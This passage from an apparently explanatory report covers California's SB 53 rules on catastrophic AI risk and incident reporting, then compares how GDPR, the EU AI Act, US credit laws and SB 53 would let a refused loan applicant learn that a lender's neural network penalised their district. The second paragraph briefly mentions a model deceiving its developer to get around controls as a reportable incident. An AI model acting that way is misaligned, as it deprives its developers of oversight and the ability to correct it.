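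The law defines catastrophic risks as certain dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what type of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR negotiated a similar arrangement with Anthropic. A large developer that breaks the law, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

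Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers physical harm, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

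### What the refused applicant could find out

The table applies each rule to the lender's neural network, assuming that the rule is in force and covers the system.

| Rule | Who must answer | Who receives the answer | What it would reveal about the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | the lender or the company that calculated the score | the applicant | that the network used the address and, in a good answer, that a different one would have led to approval |
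| AI Act, Article 86 | the lender, as deployer | the applicant | the district, if it was a main element of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 12 | the provider and the lender | the authorities | possibly that the network received "D", but not what it did with it |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | the provider | the authorities | the relevance of the address and the reasons for using it |
| Product Liability Directive | the manufacturer | an injured claimant, through a court | nothing |
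| US credit laws | the lender | the applicant | that the district was a principal reason, but not the size of the penalty |
| SB 53 | developers of the largest models | the public and the state | nothing |

An applicant in the EU should begin with the GDPR, especially if the refusal came in March 2026, before Article 86 applied. The log of this refusal shows that no loan officer opened the case, so the decision was solely automated. The applicant should ask the lender for the figures it used and an explanation of the decision, and ask directly whether an address outside D would have changed the result. If the lender replies that this information is a trade secret, the applicant can ask the data protection authority to examine the formula or the network.

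An American applicant would probably learn about the district without having to think to ask about it. But the European applicant can ask for more than the name of a factor, and a truthful answer would show that the district decided the case.

Neither would learn how many other people in D the lender had refused. These are individual rights, whereas New York's hiring law requires published figures for whole groups. In the EU, an equality body could investigate the pattern, and consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

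A lender may not know the answer to the applicant's question if its network learned the penalty without anyone noticing. Under the EU court's ruling, the lender can't reply that the network is too complicated. It could find out within minutes by running the application again with a different address.
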